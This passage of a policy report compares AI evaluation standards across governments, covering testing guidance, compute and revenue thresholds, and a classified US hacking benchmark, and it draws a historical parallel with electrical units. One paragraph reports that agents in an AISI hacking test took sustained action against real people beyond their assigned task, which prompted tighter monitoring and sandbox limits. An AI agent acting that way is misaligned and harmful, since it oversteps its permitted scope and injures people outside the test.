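Separate splits can also make institutes' results harder to compare. Suppose two institutes each choose 40 questions at random from a benchmark of 200, and both test the same model, which can answer half of the 200. The gap between their scores will have a standard deviation of about ten points, purely because they drew different questions. Both would have followed the guidance, which advises evaluators to make and document their own split if a benchmark doesn't come with one. They could avoid the problem by agreeing on a single split.

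The Network suggests labelling versions with three numbers, as in "v1.0.0". The first changes with a significant redesign, the second with an addition or adjustment, and the third with a bug fix. These numbers do not show how much a change affects the scores. Singapore's repairs to its GSM8K software in 2024 would probably have counted as bug fixes, yet they raised the score by more than six points.

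Preregistration, or settling the research plan before collecting data, comes up only in the glossary. The Network calls it best practice there, and describes it as reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before testers start setting up the model. Evaluators who read only the main text would learn to define their objective and construct in advance, but not to have someone approve the whole plan.

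The Network also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. The comparison can show that a hosting company is running a degraded version of the model, but it will not reveal an error that the evaluator and the developer share, because their scores will agree.

### What it leaves out

The guidance does not cover tests of agents, safeguards, or propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). It also leaves out human uplift studies and assessments that need experts in a particular field. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret results.

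A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would care most about several of these. A high score on a biology exam, for example, is only indirect evidence that a model could help a novice make a weapon. An uplift study measures that help more directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search.

Agreement came first where the stakes were fairly low, but perhaps for other reasons. The Network's explanation is that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle for these tests. In February, AISI noted that the conflict between openness and security is likely to matter less for public benchmarks than for tests of dangerous abilities.

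Another possible reason is that methods for the riskier tests were still changing. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had given them. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs such tests. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. If the Network had included that access in a common protocol in July, it would have had to reconsider the decision within weeks.

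However, immature methods do not explain why the Network left out refusal tests, which check whether a model turns down harmful requests. These tests are simple to automate, and members had run thousands of such prompts in ten languages by February 2025. Graders in the joint exercises often disagreed about which responses were acceptable, so the institutes' different standards of acceptable behaviour may have been the obstacle.

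The July document also adds little to two of the February principles. Members had agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, but the document doesn't explain how, even though the joint exercises had studied this. They had also agreed on several principles for reporting, but the document has little about how to write a report beyond advice on uncertainty and on recording settings.

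Other organisations are already writing guidance on the missing subjects, so when the Network reaches them, it may again find that someone else has written the first draft. In August 2026 NIST asked for comments on a draft framework for building evaluations. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations that want tests fitted to their own needs. NIST's November draft covers uplift. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives a developer's advice on testing propensities.

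### One member's draft as the base text

NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network published its principles. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

The Network refers to the NIST draft ten times in the main text of its guidance, usually for further detail. It also drew on the draft for its three principles of protocol design, which are comparability, external validity (whether results hold under real conditions) and cost control. NIST said that the February consensus reflected its work. It had an interest in playing up its influence, but these references support the claim. The other members may also have influenced the draft, since NIST published it after the American centre had met them in San Diego.

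NIST's draft has three main parts, on choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's July guidance follows the first two but has no equivalent of the third. The members agreed in less detail on how to interpret scores than on how to produce them.

Britain and Singapore also shaped the text. The Network refers readers to Britain's AISI for details on elicitation and to a Singaporean starter kit for advice on automated graders. The bibliography lists official publications from only four of the ten members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union. Members with a finished text have an advantage in this kind of work, because editing a draft takes the others much less work than writing a competing one.

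NIST accepted comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on the reliability of agents. The Network still cited the initial draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since. The Network's guidance therefore relies for much of its detail on an unfinished document that one member can revise alone. If NIST changes it substantially, the other members will have to choose between following the revision and sending evaluators to an old draft.

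### One glossary, several vocabularies

The July document ends with a glossary, the Network's main attempt so far at a common vocabulary. It defines an "evaluation" as one set of tasks and a "testing run" as a group of evaluations. The Network acknowledges in a footnote that others often call a single set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity, and it uses "benchmark" throughout its own text. If an institute reports that a model "passed the evaluation", some readers will think it passed one test and others that it passed all of them.

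"Elicitation" is more troublesome because its meaning has changed. In February, the Network used it to mean testing a model's best-case performance rather than its ordinary performance. In July, it defined capability elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to the level the construct requires, which need not be the maximum. NIST's draft calls the same process "performance optimisation". If an institute reports only that it "elicited" a model's abilities, readers cannot tell whether the score reflects best-case or ordinary performance.

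Anthropic uses "safety eval" for a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how the model responds when a user asks for harmful instructions. The Network separates propensity tests from safeguard tests and classes refusal tests as safeguard tests, so Anthropic's category covers parts of two of the Network's.

Since July, NIST has also moved away from the glossary's most basic term. A November draft on attacks against machine-learning systems uses "Agentic SI Systems" where the Network uses "AI agents" (NIST, 2026). NIST intends the draft to help establish a common language and is taking comments until 18 December.

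### Standards that arrive as software

Evaluators may align their methods faster by sharing software than by agreeing on text. The Network recommends Inspect and Moonshot, the British and Singaporean platforms from the 2024 pilot, as examples of software that can run tests and keep logs. Inspect's companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Someone who runs one usually also adopts its prompt wording, scoring code and default settings, often without deciding on each separately. Using the same software can therefore standardize many details that the Network left open.

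AISI released Inspect publicly in May 2024, and more than 240 people have contributed to it. AISI reports that other government institutions use it and that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, built its own platform on it. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also describes adoption by safety non-profits around the world, but it relies on AISI's account. In 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the computing systems needed for large-scale testing.

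Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, had its own evaluation framework but dropped it after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". Apollo switched tools during routine use and apparently found the effort acceptable, which counts against the idea that scoping is the main opportunity to align tools. But AISI selected this example to promote its software, and the case provides little evidence about changing what a test measures or how it is scored.

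A standard can spread this way without a treaty, but nobody can enforce it, because users can alter the defaults or run an old version. The Network recommends shared frameworks partly because they reduce errors in custom code, but a mistake in a popular framework will affect everyone who uses it. The 2024 pilot caught Singapore's GSM8K error because the institutes had set up their software separately.

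### Agents, Paris and the developers

The Network has chosen to focus next on agents, but it is no longer the only group trying to shape common methods. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris, committing to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards and tools. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing protocols and results. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which mentions the Network as one group that could help make results more comparable. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the same commitments under another title.

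A standard format would settle a question the Network left open in February, when participants could not agree on how flexible report templates should be. But the signatories set no deadline and did not say who would design the format or run the repository. The word "non-sensitive" also lets them withhold the findings that matter most for security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power and that it contained no shared limits on risk.

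The Dutch government lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

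Only four of the Network's ten members are on the Dutch list. Singapore, which makes Moonshot, and the United States, which wrote the draft behind the July guidance, are not on it. The Paris signatories can still build on Moonshot and the draft, but they cannot commit Singapore or the United States to the format they choose.

Britain is also working with developers directly. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) covers the practices developers need while building a model, because some risks now emerge before release. AISI says it hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it does not want to mandate requirements. This approach would give developers time to try out methods before they become formal standards, but developers may also get used to methods that suit them.

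In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the idea, modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates itself. It would test the most powerful models before release, and industry would probably provide most of its funding. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who would write the rules and whose interests those rules would protect.

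OpenAI and Anthropic are involved in both the Paris framework and the developers' planned standards body, while Google is involved only in the standards body. If that body starts testing first, it will have money, access to unreleased models and a working protocol before the Paris signatories have agreed on a format. National institutes could then face the same choice that the Network's members faced with NIST's draft, but this draft would come from the companies whose models the institutes test.

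## Thresholds already written into national rules

Legislators were deciding which models and companies the law should cover while the Network's members were agreeing on how to test models. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all have rules with a threshold for training compute, and some also have one for revenue. These thresholds are well past the scoping phase. In June 2026 the US government ordered a different kind of threshold, based on how a model performs in a classified test of hacking ability.

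### Compute and revenue triggers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish directly, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

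California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any company that trains one must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and summarise the results. The law gives companies no way to argue that a model above this threshold is harmless.

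New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same figures for compute and revenue. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute figure to a presidential decree, which also sets it at 10²⁶. But the decree adds two conditions: the system must use the most advanced technology, and it must be able to seriously affect many people's lives, safety or basic rights. A model can therefore exceed the Korean compute figure without being subject to the safety duties.

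Llama-3.1 405B, which three institutes tested in the 2024 pilot, falls between these thresholds. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, nearly four times the EU's figure but less than half of California's.

Governments can also count compute differently. The Commission's guidelines include the compute a company uses to generate artificial training data. California's SB 53 counts the original training and later modifications, such as fine-tuning, but doesn't mention generated data. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on training and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating data. By the Commission's method, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. Whether the model has crossed California's threshold depends on whether one reads the statute as including the compute used to generate data.

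### Who can move the lines

| Rule | Who can change the figure | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months (six if either asks for more time) |
| SB 53 | California's legislature and governor | A new statute, normally in force the following January |
| RAISE Act | New York's legislature and governor | A new statute |
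| AI Basic Act | South Korea's government | A new decree, usually after 40 days of public notice and approval by the cabinet |

South Korea can probably act fastest. Its science ministry published the draft decree on 12 November 2025, and the final version took effect ten weeks later. The Commission doesn't need a new law, but it needs longer because it must also consult experts before it adopts a delegated act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

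Speed matters because the same amount of compute produces more capable models as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, performance that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. A model that California's legislators would have wanted to cover could by then fall far below their threshold.

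A legislature can change its threshold late, as New York's did. The bill it passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments in early 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Although the two states aligned after the scoping phase, the change caused little disruption because no company had yet had to comply with the original version. Some differences remain, such as the deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is 72 hours in New York but usually 15 days in California.

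The federal government could also override both states' thresholds. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, President Trump told federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules, and the White House proposed a single national standard to Congress in March 2026.

### The classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.

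The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government and the developer then choose those partners together. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

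The order sets out a process for choosing a threshold for hacking ability but doesn't specify the threshold itself. Officials can therefore change it without amending the order or announcing the change. This makes the threshold easier to change than any of the four in the table, but also much harder for outsiders to track.

Officials finished the framework by the deadline, and US allies were waiting to see it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft but, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, had not seen the final details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the framework only with selected companies.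 The public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers, what the threshold is or who the trusted partners are, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out.

Since August, more has come out about who runs the American testing centre, CAISI, than about the framework. NIST describes the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial systems. The centre has also renegotiated its 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the June order doesn't mention the centre, and NIST's director has only a consulting role in developing the benchmark.

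The centre has also moved closer to the White House. In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

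Kratsios and Cairncross also hold two of the posts that the NSA director must consult before designating a model. Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble tests already under way, so the centre's methods may have shaped it. But the centre can agree on methods with the rest of the Network without having any power over the US government's threshold.

### What can governments align when a test is secret?

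There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, which would raise scores without showing much about real ability, and some tasks could teach attackers useful techniques. But secrecy removes a check on the test's quality. Ropes & Gray observed that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, and that the public cannot comment on them as it can on most federal standards. The firm added that sending a model to an American intelligence agency could raise security concerns in a foreign developer's home country.

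Other governments could still align with the parts of the order that are public. They could adopt the same 30-day access period, or similar rules for protecting a developer's secrets. They could also agree on what "advanced cyber capabilities" means, including whether it covers finding new flaws in software or only exploiting known ones. The NSA could share the test itself with allied agencies that have security clearance, though the order mentions sharing assessments only with developers and researchers.

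If the NSA shared only its decisions, an ally could use them to build a rough converter. Suppose Britain's AISI has given four models scores of 20, 35, 50 and 65 on its own hacking test, and the NSA then tells AISI that the two highest-scoring models are covered and the others are not. The American threshold must correspond to a British score between 35 and 50, and decisions on more models would narrow the range. If the model that scored 35 were covered and the one that scored 50 were not, no single cut-off on the British test could reproduce the American decisions. The two tests would be measuring different things, or the same thing with a lot of error.

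This is much cruder than the formulas laboratories use to convert blood test results between national scales. It would also go out of date if the NSA changed its benchmark without telling anyone. Still, it would let the British government know roughly what an American designation means without seeing any of the benchmark's questions.

### Thresholds that depend on test results

Companies have capability thresholds too. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, described a "High" level of hacking ability. A model would reach this level if, for instance, it could automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The description contains no score, so someone has to choose the targets, tools and number of attempts before testing whether a model has reached that level.

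The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, relies on similar thresholds. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. They must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Each company sets its own levels. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets them choose what those thresholds are.

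The compute figure in these rules determines only who must comply. Whether a model is judged dangerous depends on test results, and the law fixes much less of how that judgment is made. A company can change its thresholds for danger by rewriting its own policy, although California requires large developers to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

The number of attempts a model gets at each task can alone determine whether it crosses a capability threshold. Suppose a company will add safeguards once its model solves half the tasks in a hacking test. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 10% of the tasks with one attempt at each, but about 65% if it had ten attempts and needed only one success. The Code requires companies to put about as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker would, which narrows the range of acceptable attempts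 but doesn't set a number.

Compute thresholds largely avoid this problem, because two people who count the same operations by the same rules should get nearly the same total. Compute thresholds are also nested, since any model above 10²⁶ operations is also above 10²⁵, so a company that knows its total can check it against every law at once. Capability thresholds can't be ordered this way unless someone has compared the tests, so passing the British test may reveal little about how a model would do on the American one.

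### One model under five regimes

A hypothetical company with $300 million in annual revenue has trained a general-purpose model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations and plans to offer it in Europe, the United States and South Korea.

| Regime | Is the model covered? | Test results required |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, by presumption | Evaluations using state-of-the-art protocols, including attempts to make the model misbehave; under the Code, results on the four dangers |
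| SB 53 | No, it is below 10²⁶ | None |
| RAISE Act | No, it is below 10²⁶ | None |
| AI Basic Act | No, it is below 10²⁶ | None |
| US executive order | Only if the NSA director designates it | Hacking ability, on the classified benchmark, if the company takes part |

The company's revenue does not affect whether the EU's rules apply. It does affect the maximum fine, which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, 3% would be $9 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

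In South Korea, a foreign company may have to appoint a local representative even if none of its models reaches the compute threshold. One trigger is annual revenue of 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services. If most of this company's income comes from AI, it would probably need a representative but have no safety tests to report.

Now suppose the company uses another 6 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the model, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. It becomes a frontier developer in California and must publish basic information about the model, but it still doesn't have to publish a safety assessment, because its revenue is below $500 million. For the same reason, New York's main duties don't apply to it. South Korea may require a risk assessment if the model meets the decree's other two conditions.

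If revenue then rises to $600 million, both states will require a safety framework from the following year, even if the model hasn't changed. But if the original model turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking, neither state would require anything more of the company. Only the EU would require tests that might reveal this ability, and the American government would have to rely on the company volunteering.

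### Is one value needed?

This example supports the complaint that different triggers leave gaps. Different triggers also raise costs, because a company has to follow several definitions and prepare different documents for each government. Ropes & Gray expected compliance to become more complex for multinational companies because the American framework is voluntary and the EU's rules are mandatory. Smaller companies may find this hardest. Semafor noted that those left out of the August briefing could have to decide whether to join a framework they had not seen.

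But the triggers also serve different purposes. The EU wants to examine any model that might pose a risk across its market, so it sets a low threshold and lets companies contest the result. California reserves its most expensive duties for companies that can afford them. The NSA looks for models that could threaten American computer systems, and a small company's model could do that as easily as a large one's. A single compute or revenue threshold would serve at least one of these purposes badly.

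The case for a common threshold value is strongest where governments have the same purpose, as New York and California largely did. Elsewhere, governments would gain more from agreeing on how to count compute and run tests, and could keep their own thresholds. Agreeing on how to count compute would also be easy, since the Commission can revise its guidelines without changing the AI Act. For capability thresholds, governments would first need a shared testing protocol. Without one, two governments could write the same threshold into law and still disagree about which models had crossed it.

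On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and for common standards. They also proposed that UN members explore a new international institution that would bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and the list of signatories. The Dutch government published the call a day later. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries, rather than 20, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

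The leaders named no thresholds and proposed no way to measure them. Stanciuc listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. Of the Network's ten members, only Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore were on the Finnish list, which was still open to others.

An international institution could convene states over a compute threshold fairly soon, because developers can calculate their total compute before they finish training. It would need evaluation results that its members accept to act on a capability threshold, probably including results from the countries where companies train the most capable models. The United States and China had not signed the call. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which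 includes both countries.

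## Electrical units: national laboratories that compared their standards

Electrical engineers had trouble comparing results across borders long before AI testers did. In the late nineteenth century, countries between them used twelve units of voltage and fifteen of resistance. They chose common units in 1881, but the main national laboratories did not put the same volt into use until 1911. Since then, the laboratories have corrected the electrical units together three times, in 1948, 1990 and 2019, even though manufacturers and scientists relied on the old values and laws were sometimes based on them. This history is a good test of whether laboratories can change a measurement after people have come to rely on it.

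### Agreement on paper, 1881 to 1908

An electrical congress in Paris in 1881 gave international standing to the volt, the ampere and the ohm, the units of voltage, current and resistance. Scientists had derived them from the units of length, mass and time. But *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units* (Silsbee, 1949) explains that measuring electricity directly in those terms was slow and difficult, and that no national laboratory yet existed to do it for everyone else.

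A congress in Chicago in 1893 therefore recommended standards that any good laboratory could reproduce. An ohm was the resistance of a column of mercury 106.3 centimetres long, with a mass of 14.4521 grams, at the temperature of melting ice. An ampere was the current that deposits 0.001118 grams of silver per second in a silver voltameter, a cup of silver nitrate solution through which the current passes. The delegates defined the volt using a type of battery called the Clark cell, whose voltage they set at 1.434 volts.

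These recipes could contradict one another because voltage equals current times resistance (Ohm's law), so fixing the ohm and the ampere also fixes the volt. New experiments soon showed that 1.434 volts was nearly 0.1% too high to fit the other two recipes. The United States, Britain and France had already put this value into their rules when Germany legislated in 1898. Germany left the cell out of its law and used 1.4328 volts.

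The Bureau of Standards' *Announcement of a Change in the Value of the International Volt* (1910) describes how a difference between national volts affected trade. An American customer ordered precision wattmeters, which measure electrical power, from a German manufacturer who guaranteed their accuracy. The manufacturer forgot that the American volt differed slightly from the German one. One instrument narrowly failed its test, and the customer rejected it, although it would have passed if the two countries had used the same volt.

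Delegates from 22 countries tried again in London in 1908. They kept the mercury ohm and the silver ampere, and defined the volt from those two. They also replaced the Clark cell with the Weston cell, which laboratories had found more convenient for everyday use. But they could not finish the instructions for the silver voltameter, because the people most experienced with it disagreed about the best procedure. So they gave the Weston cell a provisional value of 1.0184 volts and left the rest to a committee.

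### One definition, five results

To find a cell's voltage, a laboratory passed a steady current through a silver voltameter and a resistor. It weighed the silver deposited in the voltameter to work out the current, then multiplied the current by the resistance. If something made the deposit too heavy, the laboratory overestimated both the current and the cell's voltage.

By March 1909, four national laboratories had measured the Weston cell this way, all using the same figure for the silver that an ampere deposits. The International Technical Committee's *Report to the International Committee on Electrical Units and Standards* (1912) lists their results.

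| Laboratory | Barrier inside the voltameter | Weston cell at 20 °C, volts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Silk and porous cups | 1.01834 |
| United States | Porous cups | 1.01837 |
| Britain | Filter paper | 1.01843 |
| United States | Filter paper | 1.01863 |
| France | Filter paper | 1.01879 |

The barrier kept loose particles from falling into the silver that the laboratory would weigh. The American laboratory, the Bureau of Standards (now NIST), got two different voltages just by changing the barrier. It later found that filter paper, when used as the barrier, altered the solution chemically and made the deposit too heavy. Most countries' official instructions required filter paper, so a laboratory could follow them exactly and get the wrong answer.

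The British laboratory had also tried both kinds of barrier and found no real difference. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone which laboratory had made a mistake. The delegates in London had specified the weight of silver to six significant figures without knowing that a piece of paper could affect the result. Similarly, three AI institutes agreed on a maths test without knowing that the software they used to read the answers would affect the scores.

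### Washington, 1910

The Americans proposed that the people who had made these measurements meet at one laboratory to resolve the differences between their results. Five scientists from the four laboratories met at the Bureau of Standards from 4 April to 25 May 1910, and brought their own cells, resistors, voltameters and chemicals.

The delegates connected ten voltameters in series, each setting up cups according to the practice at home. The same current flowed through every cup, so any difference in the weight of silver had to come from the voltameters. In the first run, something contaminated the American solution, and the German and French voltameters had accidents. Later runs showed that filter paper increased the deposit by about 150 parts per million (ppm), or 0.6 milligrams on a typical deposit of 4 grams. Wilhelm Jaeger, the German delegate, was still unconvinced at the end of April,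 but by the end of May all the delegates had agreed to leave out the filter-paper results.

The delegates never agreed on a procedure for the voltameter. Edward Rosa of the Bureau wanted one set of instructions for everybody. Jaeger thought the committee should compare the types of voltameter already in use and derive a value for the cell from them. Jaeger and the French delegate, F. Laporte, opposed completing the instructions before their laboratories had done more experiments. But the remaining disagreements were too small to change the fourth decimal place, so the committee unanimously recommended a value of 1.0183 volts for the cell. Laboratories studied the voltameter for years afterwards but, according to Silsbee, never officially adopted full instructions for it.

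The committee also had to decide how to average the cells. The Americans had brought 40 of the 104 cells, and the Germans and the French 15 each. Laporte proposed a simple average of all the normal cells, but Jaeger persuaded the others to average each laboratory's cells first, so that every laboratory counted equally. The differences between the groups show that this moved the result by less than 3 millionths of a volt, and it is easier to give each country an equal say when doing so barely changes the result.

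The meeting was cheap. Four American engineering and industry societies each paid $500 towards the European delegates' expenses, and the Bureau of Standards provided the laboratory. The United States also made the largest correction when the new value took effect on 1 January 1911. American voltage readings fell by about 0.08%, compared with about 0.03% in Germany and 0.01% in Britain. Some precision instruments needed a new resistance setting, while users could just reset others. The Bureau called the difference insignificant for a household lamp.

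Congress had written the Clark cell's value of 1.434 into an act of 1894, but the act described that value only as "practically equivalent" to the volt, so the Bureau decided that it could adopt the new value without waiting for Congress. The old act remained law until July 1950, according to the US Code's *Title 15*. A number in a statute need not prevent a correction if the legislature has marked it as approximate, but California's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations has no such qualification.

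### Three more corrections

The Bureau's 1910 view that there was "no likelihood of another change being necessary in the international volt" proved too optimistic, partly because each laboratory kept its volt in a group of cells, whose voltages drift. For years the laboratories compared their standards only occasionally, often when an American scientist was crossing the Atlantic for some other reason. By 1931 the German volt had drifted by 82 ppm. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, began systematic comparisons of cells in 1932, and France corrected its volt by 76 ppm in 1935.

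The laboratories also stopped needing the recipes. By the 1920s it was much cheaper to post a cell to a national laboratory for testing than to set up a voltameter. Scientists who measured heat electrically were tired of correcting for the difference between the recipe-based units and the "absolute" ones derived from length, mass and time. In 1928 a British committee urged an early change to absolute units because the difficulties would "increase with each year of delay". German representatives preferred to measure the ratio between the two systems and use it to keep the everyday units at their old size. This converter would have spared users the change.

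The international committee in charge chose the absolute units in 1929 but did not introduce them until 1948. It had hoped to introduce them in 1935, then postponed the date to 1940 because the measurements took longer than expected, and the war caused a further delay. The change was 340 ppm for the volt and 490 ppm for the ohm. *Electrical and photometric units changed* (1947), a notice to engineers, stated that only high-precision measurements would be noticeably affected. The American laboratory put both old and new values on its certificates for two years. Congress formally approved the new units in 1950 (*Congress establishes new values for electrical and photometric units*, 1950).

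The 1990 correction had a different cause. Since the early 1970s, laboratories had been able to produce voltages with the Josephson effect, in which a pair of superconductors under microwave radiation gives a voltage that depends only on the radiation's frequency and a constant of nature. This ended the problem of drift. But a laboratory needs a numerical value for the constant to express the result in volts, and the national laboratories had separately chosen different values, so they again disagreed despite having a sound common method. Taylor (1989), in *New Measurements Standards for 1990*, counted four Josephson standards in use.

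The laboratories planned the correction to the volt and ohm at a meeting in September 1986, more than three years ahead (Taylor 1987, *Special Report on Electrical Standards*). On 1 January 1990 the American volt grew by 9.264 parts per million and the ohm by 1.69. In *Guidelines for Implementing the New Representations of the Volt and Ohm*, Belecki, Dziuba and colleagues (1989) expected that thousands of American instruments would need adjusting. They wrote detailed instructions because many people had made mistakes after a similar change in 1969. One trap is that readings fall when the unit grows, so a cell labelled 1.018123 volts in 1989 had to be relabelled 1.018114 volts in 1990, although the cell itself had not changed.

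The most recent correction came on 20 May 2019, when a revision of the International System of Units (SI) gave exact values to the constants of nature on which the volt and the ohm are based. Voltage readings rose by about 0.107 ppm and resistance readings by about 0.018 ppm.

| Date | Change in voltage, ppm | Change in resistance, ppm | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 (US) | About 800 | None | Owners of some precision instruments |
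| 1948 | 340 | 490 | People making high-precision measurements |
| 1990 (US) | 9.264 | 1.69 | Owners of voltage instruments accurate to 50 ppm or better, or resistance instruments accurate to 10 ppm or better |
| 2019 | 0.107 | 0.018 | Laboratories with quantum standards or the very best conventional ones |

The 1990 change was far smaller than the one in 1911, but it still affected thousands of instruments because instruments had become much more accurate. Whether a change matters to a user depends on its size relative to the accuracy the user relies on. For 1990, Belecki and colleagues passed on the rule that users should adjust an instrument if the accuracy it needs is within five times the change, ignore the change if it is more than ten times, and use judgement in between. A change of 9.264 ppm takes up almost half the tolerance of a voltmeter accurate to 20 ppm, but less than 5% if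 the voltmeter is accurate to 200 ppm. For the 2019 change, the Consultative Committee for Electricity and Magnetism, CCEM (2017), advised that most instruments needed nothing until their next routine calibration.

These corrections are strong evidence that laboratories can align late. By 1911 they had years of records, a market in instruments and national laws, and they still changed. Anyone who knew the size of the change could convert an old reading with one multiplication, so carrying over past results took almost no work. The early agreements had mixed success. The 1881 decision about what the units should be has lasted, and laboratories returned to it in 1948, but they had to replace all of the 1893 instructions for measuring the units.

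### Recognising results without sharing a method

By the 1990s, regulators often wanted measurements that were traceable to their own country's national laboratory, which was awkward for companies that traded across borders. BIPM (2015) gives this as one of three reasons for the arrangement *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999). The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew it up, and the directors of 38 national measurement institutes and representatives of two international organisations signed it on 14 October 1999.

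The arrangement begins with key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same object, or very similar ones, and report a value with its uncertainty. The organisers usually combine the results into a reference value, such as an average weighted towards the more precise results. An institute's degree of equivalence is the distance of its result from the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that distance at a 95% level of confidence. Where a reference value makes no technical sense, the organisers compare the institutes' results in pairs.

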